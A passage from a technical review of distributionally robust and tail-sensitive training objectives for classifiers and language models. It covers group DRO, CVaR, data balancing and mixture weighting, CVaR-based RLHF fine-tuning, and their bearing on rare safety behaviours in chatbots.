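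DRO without groups has a further problem in classification, which arises even if the model can't fit its data. Suppose we count errors instead of adding up losses, and a classifier gets a share e of cases wrong. If e is below α, the worst share α of cases includes all the errors, so CVaR equals e/α. With α at 5%, a classifier with 2% errors has a CVaR of 40%, and one with 3% errors has a CVaR of 60%. The first has the lower CVaR even if all its errors fall on one minority and the second's are spread evenly. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, also prove that for a broad family of DRO objectives, including those that use KL balls, minimizing the worst-case error rate is essentially the same as minimizing the ordinary error rate.

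In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of an error count. For binary classification, Hu and colleagues show that DRO then amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without directing it toward any particular group. They recommend building in assumptions about how the data might shift, and named groups are one such assumption. Group DRO avoids the problem because any weight it puts on a group's errors also goes to that group's correct answers. This objection to DRO is weaker when the loss itself is the quantity of interest, as it may be for next-word prediction, and stronger for safety behaviours that a model either shows or doesn't.

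### Do larger models help the worst group?

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes, using fixed example weights that gave every group the same total weight. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As the width increased, training error went to zero and average test error fell, but worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they put a simple classifier on top of a fixed network and varied the number of random features. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 features, but never below 42.4% once the classifier could fit all the training data.

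Their explanation is that large networks tend toward solutions that require memorizing few examples. In Waterbirds, the rule "water background means waterbird" is wrong on 240 of the 4,795 training images. Suppose that a rule based on the bird itself were wrong on 300, perhaps because those images are blurry. A large network could fit everything under either rule, but it would have fewer images to memorize under the background rule. A small network can't memorize the exceptions, so if they carry a lot of weight, it has to rely on the bird's features. Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this account. Larger models did worse on the worst group only if the majority was large enough and the misleading clue was informative enough compared with the real features. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

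Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found no such harm. They trained several kinds of network at many sizes with ERM. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers, and larger pretrained BERT models did better on MultiNLI. Size made little difference on CelebA, or for networks trained from scratch.

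The two studies are compatible because they differed in training objective and pretraining. In the 2020 study, increasing model size hurt worst-group accuracy under reweighting, where small models had done well. With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size, so larger models could do little further harm. The larger networks that Pham and colleagues fine-tuned had also probably learned better features during pretraining, from far more varied images, whereas adding random features to a fixed network increases flexibility but provides little new information.

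The theoretical results also depend on the setting. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analyses a regression problem in which the two groups have identical inputs but different rules relating inputs to outputs. Under ERM, larger random-feature models always predict the minority better, but extra parameters can make a plain linear model worse when the data contain little noise. The problem contains no misleading clue, so these results don't contradict the memorization account.

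A larger pretrained model is a reasonable choice for a developer who uses ERM and doesn't know the groups. A developer who relies on group weights should be more careful, because weights that work on a small model may stop working on a larger one that can memorize the exceptions.

### Balancing the groups

If the weights have no effect on a large network, a developer can change the data instead. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size. This keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but the background then points to the wrong label in half of them, so relying on it no longer reduces how many images the network must memorize. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on everything, both on average and on the worst group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group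 Error?* (2022) proves a version of this result for max-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared balancing with group DRO on four datasets. The fourth, CivilComments, consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings, ran each five times, and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

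| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The differences between group DRO and the two simple methods were within the margin of error except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was ahead by more than 8 points. Discarding data also made training about seven times faster. These results support fairly well Słowik and Bottou's point that a well-chosen mixture can give most of the benefit of group DRO, even when the mixture is just equal group sizes.

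ERM did surprisingly well. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.5%, compared with the 6.7% to 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their settings and stopping points. When Idrissi and colleagues chose these by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and by 14.9 points for group DRO. Group DRO then reached only 65.6%, compared with 73.5% for ERM models chosen by worst-group accuracy. On these datasets, choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy improved that accuracy more than training on the worst group's loss did. A team that can label only a limited number of rare cases should therefore probably put some of them in the validation set first.

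Discarding data to balance the chatbot's training set would leave only 100 ordinary examples alongside the 100 from users in distress, which is far too few. It could make sense for a short final stage of training, after the model has learned from the rest of the data. Drawing rare examples more often avoids discarding any data, and it can work where loss weights fail. In private training, for instance, each example's gradient is capped so that nobody can infer an individual's data from the model. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, point out that this cap can cancel the extra weight on a minority example. They instead draw more examples from groups on which the model does poorly, and adjust the cap to match.

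### Groups that nobody labelled

Group DRO and balancing both require someone to name the groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when a group is in the data but not named. They prove that any set of two or more groups contains at least one whose omission has one of two results. Either ERM already minimizes the worst loss over the remaining groups, so group DRO offers no improvement, or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

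The proof starts from the fact that ERM minimizes the average over all groups. A model with different group losses must be worse than ERM on at least one group, since otherwise its average would be lower. Suppose that the group DRO solution for the full list is such a model, and omit a group on which it is worse. If the best achievable worst-case loss over the remaining groups is the same as before, the old solution is still optimal and still worse than ERM on the omitted group. If it is lower, the new solution's loss on the omitted group must be at least as high as the old worst case, because otherwise the new solution would have beaten the best possible result on the full list. (A separate argument covers the case in which ERM already solves the full problem.)

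The proposition guarantees only that some such group exists, and that group may well be the majority. With one common and one rare group, group DRO normally raises the common group's loss to help the rare one, so the common group is the one harmed by being left out. The proof doesn't show that leaving out a rare safety behaviour makes that behaviour worse.

Gourabathina and colleagues also simulated an omitted group whose clues pointed the opposite way from those of the known groups. Group DRO lowered accuracy on it by 6 to 40 points in twelve settings, in one case from 85.1% to 44.8%. They gave the omitted group no weight in group DRO, while ERM trained on it normally, so harm was to be expected. A developer can guard against this by putting all unlabelled examples into a group of their own.

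On real data, the omitted groups did not suffer in this way. The researchers revealed one attribute at a time, such as race in the chest X-rays of CheXpert, then measured the worst accuracy over combinations of race and gender. Group DRO reached 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ERM, although its average accuracy was lower, at 80.9% against 88.6%. On CivilComments, where the known attribute was whether a comment mentioned one particular identity, group DRO scored 63% to 67% on the worst of all the identity groups, against 48% for ERM. Models probably failed on the known and omitted groups for similar reasons in these datasets. The danger is greater when the groups need opposite treatment. For example, a chatbot trained heavily on users with mania might become too cautious with people who are merely excited about a new job.

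The same study tests whether a tail-sensitive objective can work without group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when the researchers had no group labels for training or choosing settings. GRACE and MIMIC-IV are datasets of medical records. MARLA is the method proposed by Gourabathina and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
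| CelebA | 57.6 | 60.2 | 82.8 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 50.2 | 75.3 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 62.9 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| GRACE | 93.3 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1 | 38.3 | 78.2 |

CVaR beat ERM on three datasets and did worse on four, two of them by a wide margin. Its performance seems to depend heavily on its settings. On MIMIC-IV, it reached 76.3% when the researchers could choose the settings by accuracy across racial groups. These results are weak evidence that CVaR will find neglected cases on its own.

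MARLA did better than both on every dataset. It starts from a trained ERM model and gives each example in a held-out set a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct label and γ is a constant. These are the weights of TERM with 1 − p in place of the loss. Since 1 − p can't exceed 1, the weight of a mislabelled example is limited, although it is still too high. MARLA then finds the few directions in the network's internal representation along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a small correction to the outputs using only those directions. Without this restriction, worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was 56.4% instead of 75.3%.

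Gourabathina and colleagues note that the correction can't recover features that the network lacks or encodes poorly. A model of limited capacity would lack such features after neglecting a rare task. The large gains on Waterbirds and CheXpert suggest that the ERM networks there had learned useful features for the minority but weren't using them.

### Separate thresholds instead of different training

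A model that is unreliable on a rare group does less harm if its output shows how uncertain it is. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The classifier scores each label and includes those whose score passes a threshold. Developers use held-out data to set the threshold for a target coverage, such as 90%, where coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label.

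An ERM classifier built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land when all groups shared one threshold. The majority largely determines that threshold, and its scores differ from the minority's. Giving each group its own threshold raised coverage of the worst group to 85% without retraining. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate ones.

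High coverage does not guarantee accurate predictions, however. With only two labels, a set that contains both is always right but gives the user no information. In the CLIP example, separate thresholds increased the average size of the worst group's sets from 1.08 labels to 1.28, and the best of the robust training methods brought this down to 1.16. When Octadion and colleagues retrained a whole ResNet-50 with group DRO, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.6% to 73.8%. Better training thus reduces a model's uncertainty about a rare group, which separate thresholds only make visible. As the researchers acknowledge, separate thresholds also achieve the target coverage more or less by construction, so the more informative finding is how badly a shared threshold can fail.

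Separate thresholds for each group could help a system decide when a chatbot should hand a conversation to a person, but they too require labelled examples. For a 90% target, a group's threshold is the score at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, when its n held-out examples are sorted by score. The group therefore needs at least 9 examples. A 99.9% target needs at least 999, which may be too many to collect for unusual presentations of mania in a language with little data.

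### From a few named groups to rare safety behaviours

These benchmarks closely resemble some safety problems. Suppose a chatbot refuses any request that mentions a weapon and complies with almost anything else. A developer can define four groups by whether a request is harmful and whether it mentions a weapon, and the smallest group might well make up 1% of a fine-tuning set. The results on Waterbirds and CelebA should carry over reasonably well to this case.

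These experiments are a less reliable guide to behaviours that require separate knowledge. A waterbird has the same beak and feet on land as on water, so training a network to use the bird's features helps with both groups. This may explain why group DRO lowered average accuracy by no more than three points in the 2019 study. Recognizing mania requires some features that ordinary conversation doesn't, and in a model short of capacity, storing them would displace something else.

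The number of groups also matters. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania are about a hundred times rarer than the smallest groups in these datasets, and a developer who divided them by symptom, language and style could end up with a thousand groups instead of four. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on every one of those groups, and each had 56 test examples, several groups would score below 80% by chance. An objective or model-selection rule based only on the worst group would then be responding to noise, so a developer with many small groups would have to merge them or collect more examples of each.

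## Experiments in language-model pretraining

Pretraining text has no labelled groups like those in Waterbirds, so researchers must define groups before applying tail-sensitive objectives to it. Most have grouped text by topic or by source, such as news, reviews or computer code. These groups are much broader than a rare safety behaviour and contain a lot of text that no model can predict.

### Topics and the worst sentences

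Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, showed how common text can crowd out rare text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word (lower is better). A language model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. With a training mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity rose to 43. In their experiments, the number of sentences from reviews stayed at 500,000 while the researchers added news, so a lack of review text can't explain the decline. (Every run had the same number of steps, however, so the model also saw each review sentence less often.)

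Their remedy was a form of CVaR over topics:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts the training sentences into ten topics.
2. A very simple model, which predicts each word from the previous one, estimates how hard each topic is to predict.
3. During training, the software tracks how far the main model's loss on each topic exceeds this estimate.
4. The topics with the largest excess, up to a share α of the data, get 1/α times their usual weight. The others get a tenth of theirs.

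This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, which undid about half the damage from the news. The method needed both the topics and the difficulty estimates. When Oren and colleagues applied CVaR to single sentences instead of topics, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst cases could consist entirely of garbled sentences. Without the difficulty estimates, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is inherently harder to predict than reviews.

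The method would be hard to use for very rare behaviours. The researchers never set α below 0.2, because smaller values made training unstable. That is 2,000 times the share of users in distress in the chatbot's data. The extra weight also seems to have helped typical reviews most. In the printed examples, topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than plain training to stock sentences about food and service. Plain training did better on a review that mentions a girlfriend's accident and a ride with fire and rescue, presumably because news reports contain many accidents. A developer who gave more weight to conversations about mood might likewise improve the chatbot's performance in ordinary ones and worsen it in emergencies.

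### Choosing a data mixture with group DRO

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose training data. They worked mainly with the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, including Wikipedia, GitHub and patents. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture with the ordinary average loss.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. In place of each domain's loss, use its excess loss, meaning the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's.
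3. Average the domain weights over the whole run, resample the data in those proportions, and train a large model on the result with the ordinary average loss.

The large model therefore minimizes an average over a different mixture, which is what Słowik and Bottou say group DRO amounts to in practice.

With small proxy models of 280 million parameters and a main model of 8 billion, average accuracy on five tests rose by 6.5 percentage points. The main model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps, and the two small models added only 8% to the computation. The share of general web pages in the training data rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10% to 0.4%. All eight domains that made up less than 1% of the original data were given more weight. Loss fell in every domain, including the 13 whose weight was reduced. Xie and colleagues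 suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains both need few examples, and that the text in between teaches the model things useful in every domain.

Reallocating scarce capacity can't improve every domain. If the baseline had reached the lowest possible average loss on its mixture, no model of the same size could have beaten it on all 22 domains. The baseline must have stopped short of that loss, which is unsurprising after about 105 billion tokens, or 13 per parameter. DoReMi seems mainly to have made training faster, which is valuable but weak evidence about what a fully trained model would neglect.

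### When the weights come from a smaller model

DoReMi assumes that a mixture chosen on a small model suits a large one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* points out that the size-dependent thresholds for learning facts are a reason to doubt this. If the measured exponent of 1.152 held from 280 million parameters to 8 billion, the threshold frequency would be about 48 times as high for the small model. If the large model started to learn a dataset of facts when the dataset made up 1% of the data, the small model would learn nothing from it until its share reached about a third.

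Weighting datasets by excess loss adds to this problem. If the reference model has learned nothing from a rare dataset, the proxy can match the reference model's high loss without learning anything. The excess loss then stays near zero, and the dataset loses weight even though the large model could have learned it.

Direct tests on broad domains are more encouraging. Xie and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models using domain weights from proxy models of 70 million, 150 million, 280 million and 1 billion parameters. All four larger models beat the baseline in every domain. The highest domain loss was 1.71 for the baseline and 1.63, 1.56, 1.46 and 1.58 for the four models, in order of proxy size. The largest proxy did not produce the best weights by this measure, and it favoured a different collection of web pages.

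Small proxy models may work here because broad domains resemble languages. In the translation experiments of Fernandes and colleagues, a language's effective share of the model depended on its weight in the mixture, not on the model's size. Results for a narrow set of facts, or for the details of a safety behaviour, may not transfer as well from small models to large ones.

The same study includes a small comparison of training objectives at two model sizes. The proxy models were trained directly with group DRO, while the models trained on resampled data used the average loss.

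| Parameters | Training | Average loss over domains | Highest domain loss | Domains better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Baseline | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| 280 million | Group DRO (proxy) | 2.27 | 2.33 | 19 of 22 |
| 280 million | Average loss, resampled data | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion | Baseline | 1.87 | 1.94 | – |
| 1 billion | Group DRO (proxy) | 2.02 | 2.11 | 0 of 22 |
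| 1 billion | Average loss, resampled data | 1.83 | 1.92 | 19 of 22 |

Group DRO helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. The larger proxy did worse even in the domains that the objective was meant to protect, which points to a failure of optimization and doesn't show that large models can do without tail-sensitive objectives. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the proxy applies its weights. It draws equally from all domains and multiplies their losses by the weights, whereas the main model draws more examples from the favoured domains. With the 280-million-parameter proxy's final weights, a loss on general web pages would count about 13 times as much as under equal weights, although such pages made up only one example in 22.

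None of these pretraining studies varies both model size and training objective on a mixture that contains a rare behaviour. A natural first step would be to extend the biography experiments by training models of 70 million and 410 million parameters on the same mixture under several objectives. The result would probably depend on how the objective measures loss. A biography has about 46 bits of facts spread over roughly 100 tokens, so failing to learn any of the facts adds only about 0.3 nats to the loss per token. The rest of the biography is formulaic, so its loss would still be much lower than that of web text, and plain group DRO would give more weight to the web text. DoReMi's excess loss would be near zero on the biographies if the reference model had not learned them either. Only regret, measured against a model trained on the biographies alone, would clearly identify them as neglected.

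### Adjusting domain weights during training

Two studies from 2026 change the domain weights while the main model trains. One of them, *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds a penalty to group DRO that pulls the domain weights toward equality. If the penalty is the KL divergence, the objective is TERM applied to domains instead of single examples. The penalty also limits the effective tilt, which in plain group DRO keeps growing as long as one domain's loss stays highest.

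The paper is mostly theoretical, but it includes a preliminary test in which a language model with 1.3 billion parameters continued pretraining for up to 92 million tokens. Mean accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.9%, compared with 48.9% for an update rule like DoReMi's. About two thirds of the difference comes from one task, a set of yes-or-no questions, and accuracy was slightly lower on four others. Both methods were tail-sensitive, so the test doesn't show how either would compare with the average loss.

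A data mixture normally controls both how much text from a domain a model sees and how strongly errors on that text change its parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these two effects in *Beyond Data Schedule*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, always with seven times as much general knowledge text as mathematics. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

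| Training on the same amounts of text | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Mixed, equal loss weights | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Mixed, double weight on mathematics losses | 32.3% | 38.6% |
| Mixed, weights set automatically | 32.2% | 39.8% |

Doubling the weight on the rarer domain improved both scores. The order of training had an even larger effect on mathematics. The model lost almost all of its mathematical ability when knowledge text came last.

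The automatic rule, called LARE, makes each domain's weight proportional to 1/√loss. Domains with high losses get less weight because their gradients tend to be noisier. Once the weights had settled in this run, mathematics had on average about 2.3 times the weight of knowledge, which implies that its loss was about a fifth as high. Group DRO on the plain losses would have moved weight toward the domains with high losses.

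LARE also helped in a longer run of 240 billion tokens, in which mathematics and code each made up about 6% of the data. Scores improved on all five tests, with GSM8K accuracy rising from 29.7% to 46.8%. Most of the results come from single runs, but a gain of 17 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The rarer domains benefited because they were easy to predict, and the same rule would reduce the weight of a rare domain with high losses. If the chatbot's users in distress formed a domain with a loss of 10, and ordinary conversations had a loss of 2, LARE would give each distress example less than half the weight of an ordinary one.

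The success of loss weights here seems to conflict with the poor results of DoReMi's larger proxy. One plausible reason for the difference is that a factor of two or three is much less extreme than the weights group DRO can produce. LARE's weights were also nearly constant after an initial period, so the training objective changed little from then on.

### Learning more facts with the ordinary loss

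Developers can also keep average loss as the training objective and change how often the model sees each rare item. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* tests two ways to do this without giving the rare dataset a larger share of training. The first is to discard part of the dataset at random. The researchers trained models with 410 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 1.28 million invented biographies. The table shows recalled facts as a percentage of the facts in all 1.28 million biographies, including the discarded ones.

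| Biographies kept | 25% | 50% | 56.25% | 62.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 23.5% | 37.5% | 39.8% | near 0 | near 0 |

The threshold explains this odd result. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 facts makes up 10% of the training data, so that each fact accounts for 0.01%. If the model learns only facts that account for at least 0.015%, it learns none of them. If the developer discards 500 and the rest still make up 10% of the data, each remaining fact accounts for 0.02%, and the model learns all 500. The developer does best by keeping as many facts as will stay above the threshold, about 666 here, because keeping a few more would push all of them below it. The actual results follow this pattern closely, with a collapse between 56.25% and 62.5%.

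Discarding data also helped on real text. When researchers continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 10% Wikipedia biographies, discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. They stopped a run if the loss on general text rose by more than 0.05, so the gain did not come from sacrificing general ability.

The second method keeps every biography and adds compact restatements, each with just a name, a birth date and an occupation in a fixed format. These raise the frequency of each fact while using few tokens. Restatements amounting to 10% of the original dataset's length roughly doubled the frequency and quadrupled the number of facts learned. At 30%, the frequency roughly tripled and the model learned 20 times as many facts. This disproportionate gain suggests that many facts had been just below the threshold.

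Restatement is the better choice for safety-relevant material, because randomly discarding half of the warning signs of mania would be unacceptable. It may work well for teaching the signs, which are facts, but it is less likely to train a model to detect them in a long, rambling conversation, because a model can learn a fact in one format and fail to use it in another, as Howe and Wingate found. A sensible mixture would probably combine short statements of the important facts with varied full conversations.

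### The optimizer as a separate influence

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, and it can affect how well a model learns rare items even if the loss and the data stay the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the widely used optimizer Adam with a newer one, Muon, in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained models with 160 million parameters to answer questions about 32,768 invented people. The most frequent person appeared in 196,608 training examples, while half appeared in only six each.

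Muon and Adam both reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, Muon learned faster and was substantially more accurate than Adam, which did better than gradient descent with momentum. Most of Muon's advantage came from using it on the parts of the network that store associations, namely the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that determine what information is passed on. Using it only on the matrices that determine which words attend to each other helped little.

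The proposed mechanism relies on splitting the gradient of a weight matrix into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength. Suppose one direction stores a fact that appears in 99% of the examples and another stores a fact that appears in the other 1%. Early in training, their strengths are about 0.99 and 0.01, so gradient descent moves 99 times as far toward the common fact as toward the rare one. Muon keeps the directions but sets all the strengths equal, so it moves equally far toward both. Adam rescales each entry of the matrix separately, which also equalizes the movement if the facts use different entries but can leave a large imbalance if they share them.

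Wang and colleagues prove that Muon learns all facts almost equally well in a simplified model, but their proof assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as facts, and so has room for all of them. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for image classes with a twentieth as many examples as the others, especially early in training. In its linear analysis, however, a simplified Muon and gradient descent eventually reach the same solution. Muon therefore seems to help mostly by speeding up the learning of rare items, and it may do little when capacity is scarce. It also can't strengthen a direction absent from the gradient, which is a problem when most batches contain no rare example.

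Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments give a rough estimate of the optimizer's effect. With the mixture and loss weights unchanged, switching from a version of Adam to Muon raised the GSM8K score from 21.9% to 27.7%, while MMLU barely changed. Using automatic loss weights with Muon raised GSM8K to 39.8%. A study that compares training objectives should therefore use the same optimizer throughout and tune it separately for each objective.

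### Giving hard tokens less weight in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good replies, and several recent methods deliberately give less weight to the tokens that the model predicts worst. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare a range of these methods in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. One method, TALR, gives each token a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its loss and τ is a positive constant. These are TERM's weights with a tilt of −1/τ. Another replaces the usual loss, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. This multiplies the token's gradient by p. Others ignore every token whose probability is below a cutoff.

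These methods aim to improve reasoning or to limit how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal, so a token to which it assigns a very low probability may be an error or an arbitrary choice of wording. Training the model to reproduce such tokens can disrupt abilities it already has.

The same practice could easily suppress a rare safety behaviour. Suppose a user shows signs of mania, and the model gives the first word of the ideal reply a probability of 0.01. With the loss 1 − p, the gradient from that word is a hundredth of its usual size. This does little harm if the model tends to give a different but equally good reply, but if it tends to encourage the user's delusions, the method discards most of the correction. Developers can avoid this by applying the ordinary loss, or a higher weight, to examples they know are relevant to safety.

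Giving hard groups more weight can also work in fine-tuning, provided the model does not memorize them. *STaR-DRO* (2026) gives more weight to groups whose losses stay high, and tests this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Making the penalty on large parameters ten times stronger lowered the validation loss in every group defined by an annotation code and narrowed the gaps between them. This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found for image classifiers.

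Results measured right after fine-tuning can also mislead if more training follows. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles under many objectives, then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning. The objective that ignored improbable tokens produced the best scores before reinforcement learning and the worst after it.

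## Experiments in preference training and reinforcement learning

Pretraining and fine-tuning teach a model to reproduce text that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. Because the model can produce many different outputs for the same prompt, its worst cases now include occasional bad outputs on prompts it normally handles well.

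### What expected reward leaves in the tail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. Developers fine-tune a model on good replies. They then ask people to compare pairs of replies, and train a reward model, a separate network that gives higher scores to the kinds of reply people preferred. Finally, the chatbot writes replies to many prompts, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to maximize

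(expected reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. It keeps the text fluent and limits drift toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

Expected reward gives little weight to rare failures, just as average loss does. Suppose a chatbot receives a reward of 1 for an ordinary reply and −10 for a harmful one, and one reply in 10,000 is harmful. The harmful replies lower the expected reward by only 0.0011.

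With perfect training, the chatbot would do better than this arithmetic suggests. Training would multiply each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale the results to add up to one. With β = 2, this would divide the harmful reply's probability by about 245, from one in 10,000 to one in 2.4 million.

Several tail-sensitive objectives have the same ideal solution. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, prove this for the worst group of prompts, provided that the prompt identifies the group. It also holds for CVaR over the outputs to a prompt if the KL penalty is part of each output's score:

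score = reward − β log(p/p₀)

Here p₀ and p are the output's probabilities before and after training. In the ideal solution, all outputs for a prompt have the same score, because a harmful output's low probability exactly offsets its low reward. The mean of the worst tenth then equals the overall mean. No other solution has a higher overall mean, and a tail mean can't exceed the overall mean, so no other solution has a higher tail mean.

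Objectives of this kind can therefore change the result only when the model or its training falls short of the ideal. In practice both do. (Applying CVaR to the reward alone, and subtracting the penalty afterwards, does change the ideal solution and makes harmful outputs rarer still.)

### Difficult prompts and unlucky outputs

Suppose the chatbot replies badly to 90% of users in distress and to one in 10,000 other users. If 100 out of a million conversations are with users in distress, it gives about 90 bad replies to them and about 100 to everyone else. The two totals are similar, but different objectives address the two groups of bad replies.

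Group DRO on average rewards would shift weight to the users in distress, since the average for everyone else is almost perfect. CVaR over the outputs to each prompt would target the worst replies, but if developers then average the result over prompts, users in distress still count for only 0.01% of the total. Pooling all prompts and outputs before taking the worst share can cover both kinds of failure if both appear in the sample.

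### Training on the lowest-scoring outputs

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, pool the outputs. Their method maximizes CVaR, the mean reward over the lowest share α, and works as follows:

1. The model continues each of B prompts.
2. The reward model scores the results.
3. The software keeps the B₀ continuations with the lowest scores and discards the rest.
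4. A standard algorithm, PPO, updates the model using only those continuations, with the usual KL penalty.

A model trained only on its failures from the start would have few successful examples to learn from. The researchers therefore begin with a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, and use the whole batch for the first i₀ updates. After that, the number of samples used in each update, B₀, falls steadily to αB, where B is the batch size. With a batch of 100 and α = 0.4, B₀ would fall from 100 to 40. In the settings they compared, B₀ reached its final value only 95% of the way through training.

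They tested the method on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model continued the opening of a film review, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. In two others, it continued comments or web text and was rewarded for avoiding toxicity. The table gives mean scores on the most negative or toxic prompts (higher is better).

| Task | Fine-tuning only | Expected reward | CVaR |
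|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between the three training runs could explain. On film reviews, the runs varied so much that the difference is only about two standard errors. A single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J raised the review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

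The drawback was a small rise in perplexity on positive reviews, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J, so the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text of this kind. Smaller values of α raised both the reward and the perplexity. The variety of words in the outputs barely changed.

According to Chaudhary and colleagues, CVaR training also beat expected-reward training across the whole range of prompts. An objective that ignores most of the good outputs should not produce a higher average than one that maximizes the average. Either the expected-reward models could still have improved with more training, or the CVaR models moved further from their starting point, as their higher perplexity also suggests. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much of the gain came from the objective.

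A higher score did not always mean a better output, either. One prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off after the words "The acting". In the CVaR model's continuation, the reviewer called the acting fantastic and said they would watch the film over and over. The classifier gave this a positive score, although it makes no sense after such a negative opening.

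The tail was also very broad. The researchers tried values of α between 0.2 and 0.4, so training covered at least the worst fifth of outputs. Oren and colleagues' pretraining experiments used a very broad tail too.

### One model with adjustable caution

A medical chatbot may need more caution than one that helps with fiction, but training a separate model for each value of α takes a lot of compute. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input. The chosen α determines how the model mixes five sets of small adjustments to its attention parameters. This adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

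Their objective applies CVaR to the outputs for each prompt, then averages over prompts. They trained a small network to predict the tail threshold for each prompt and each α, instead of discarding the better outputs. They trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested at the values in between.

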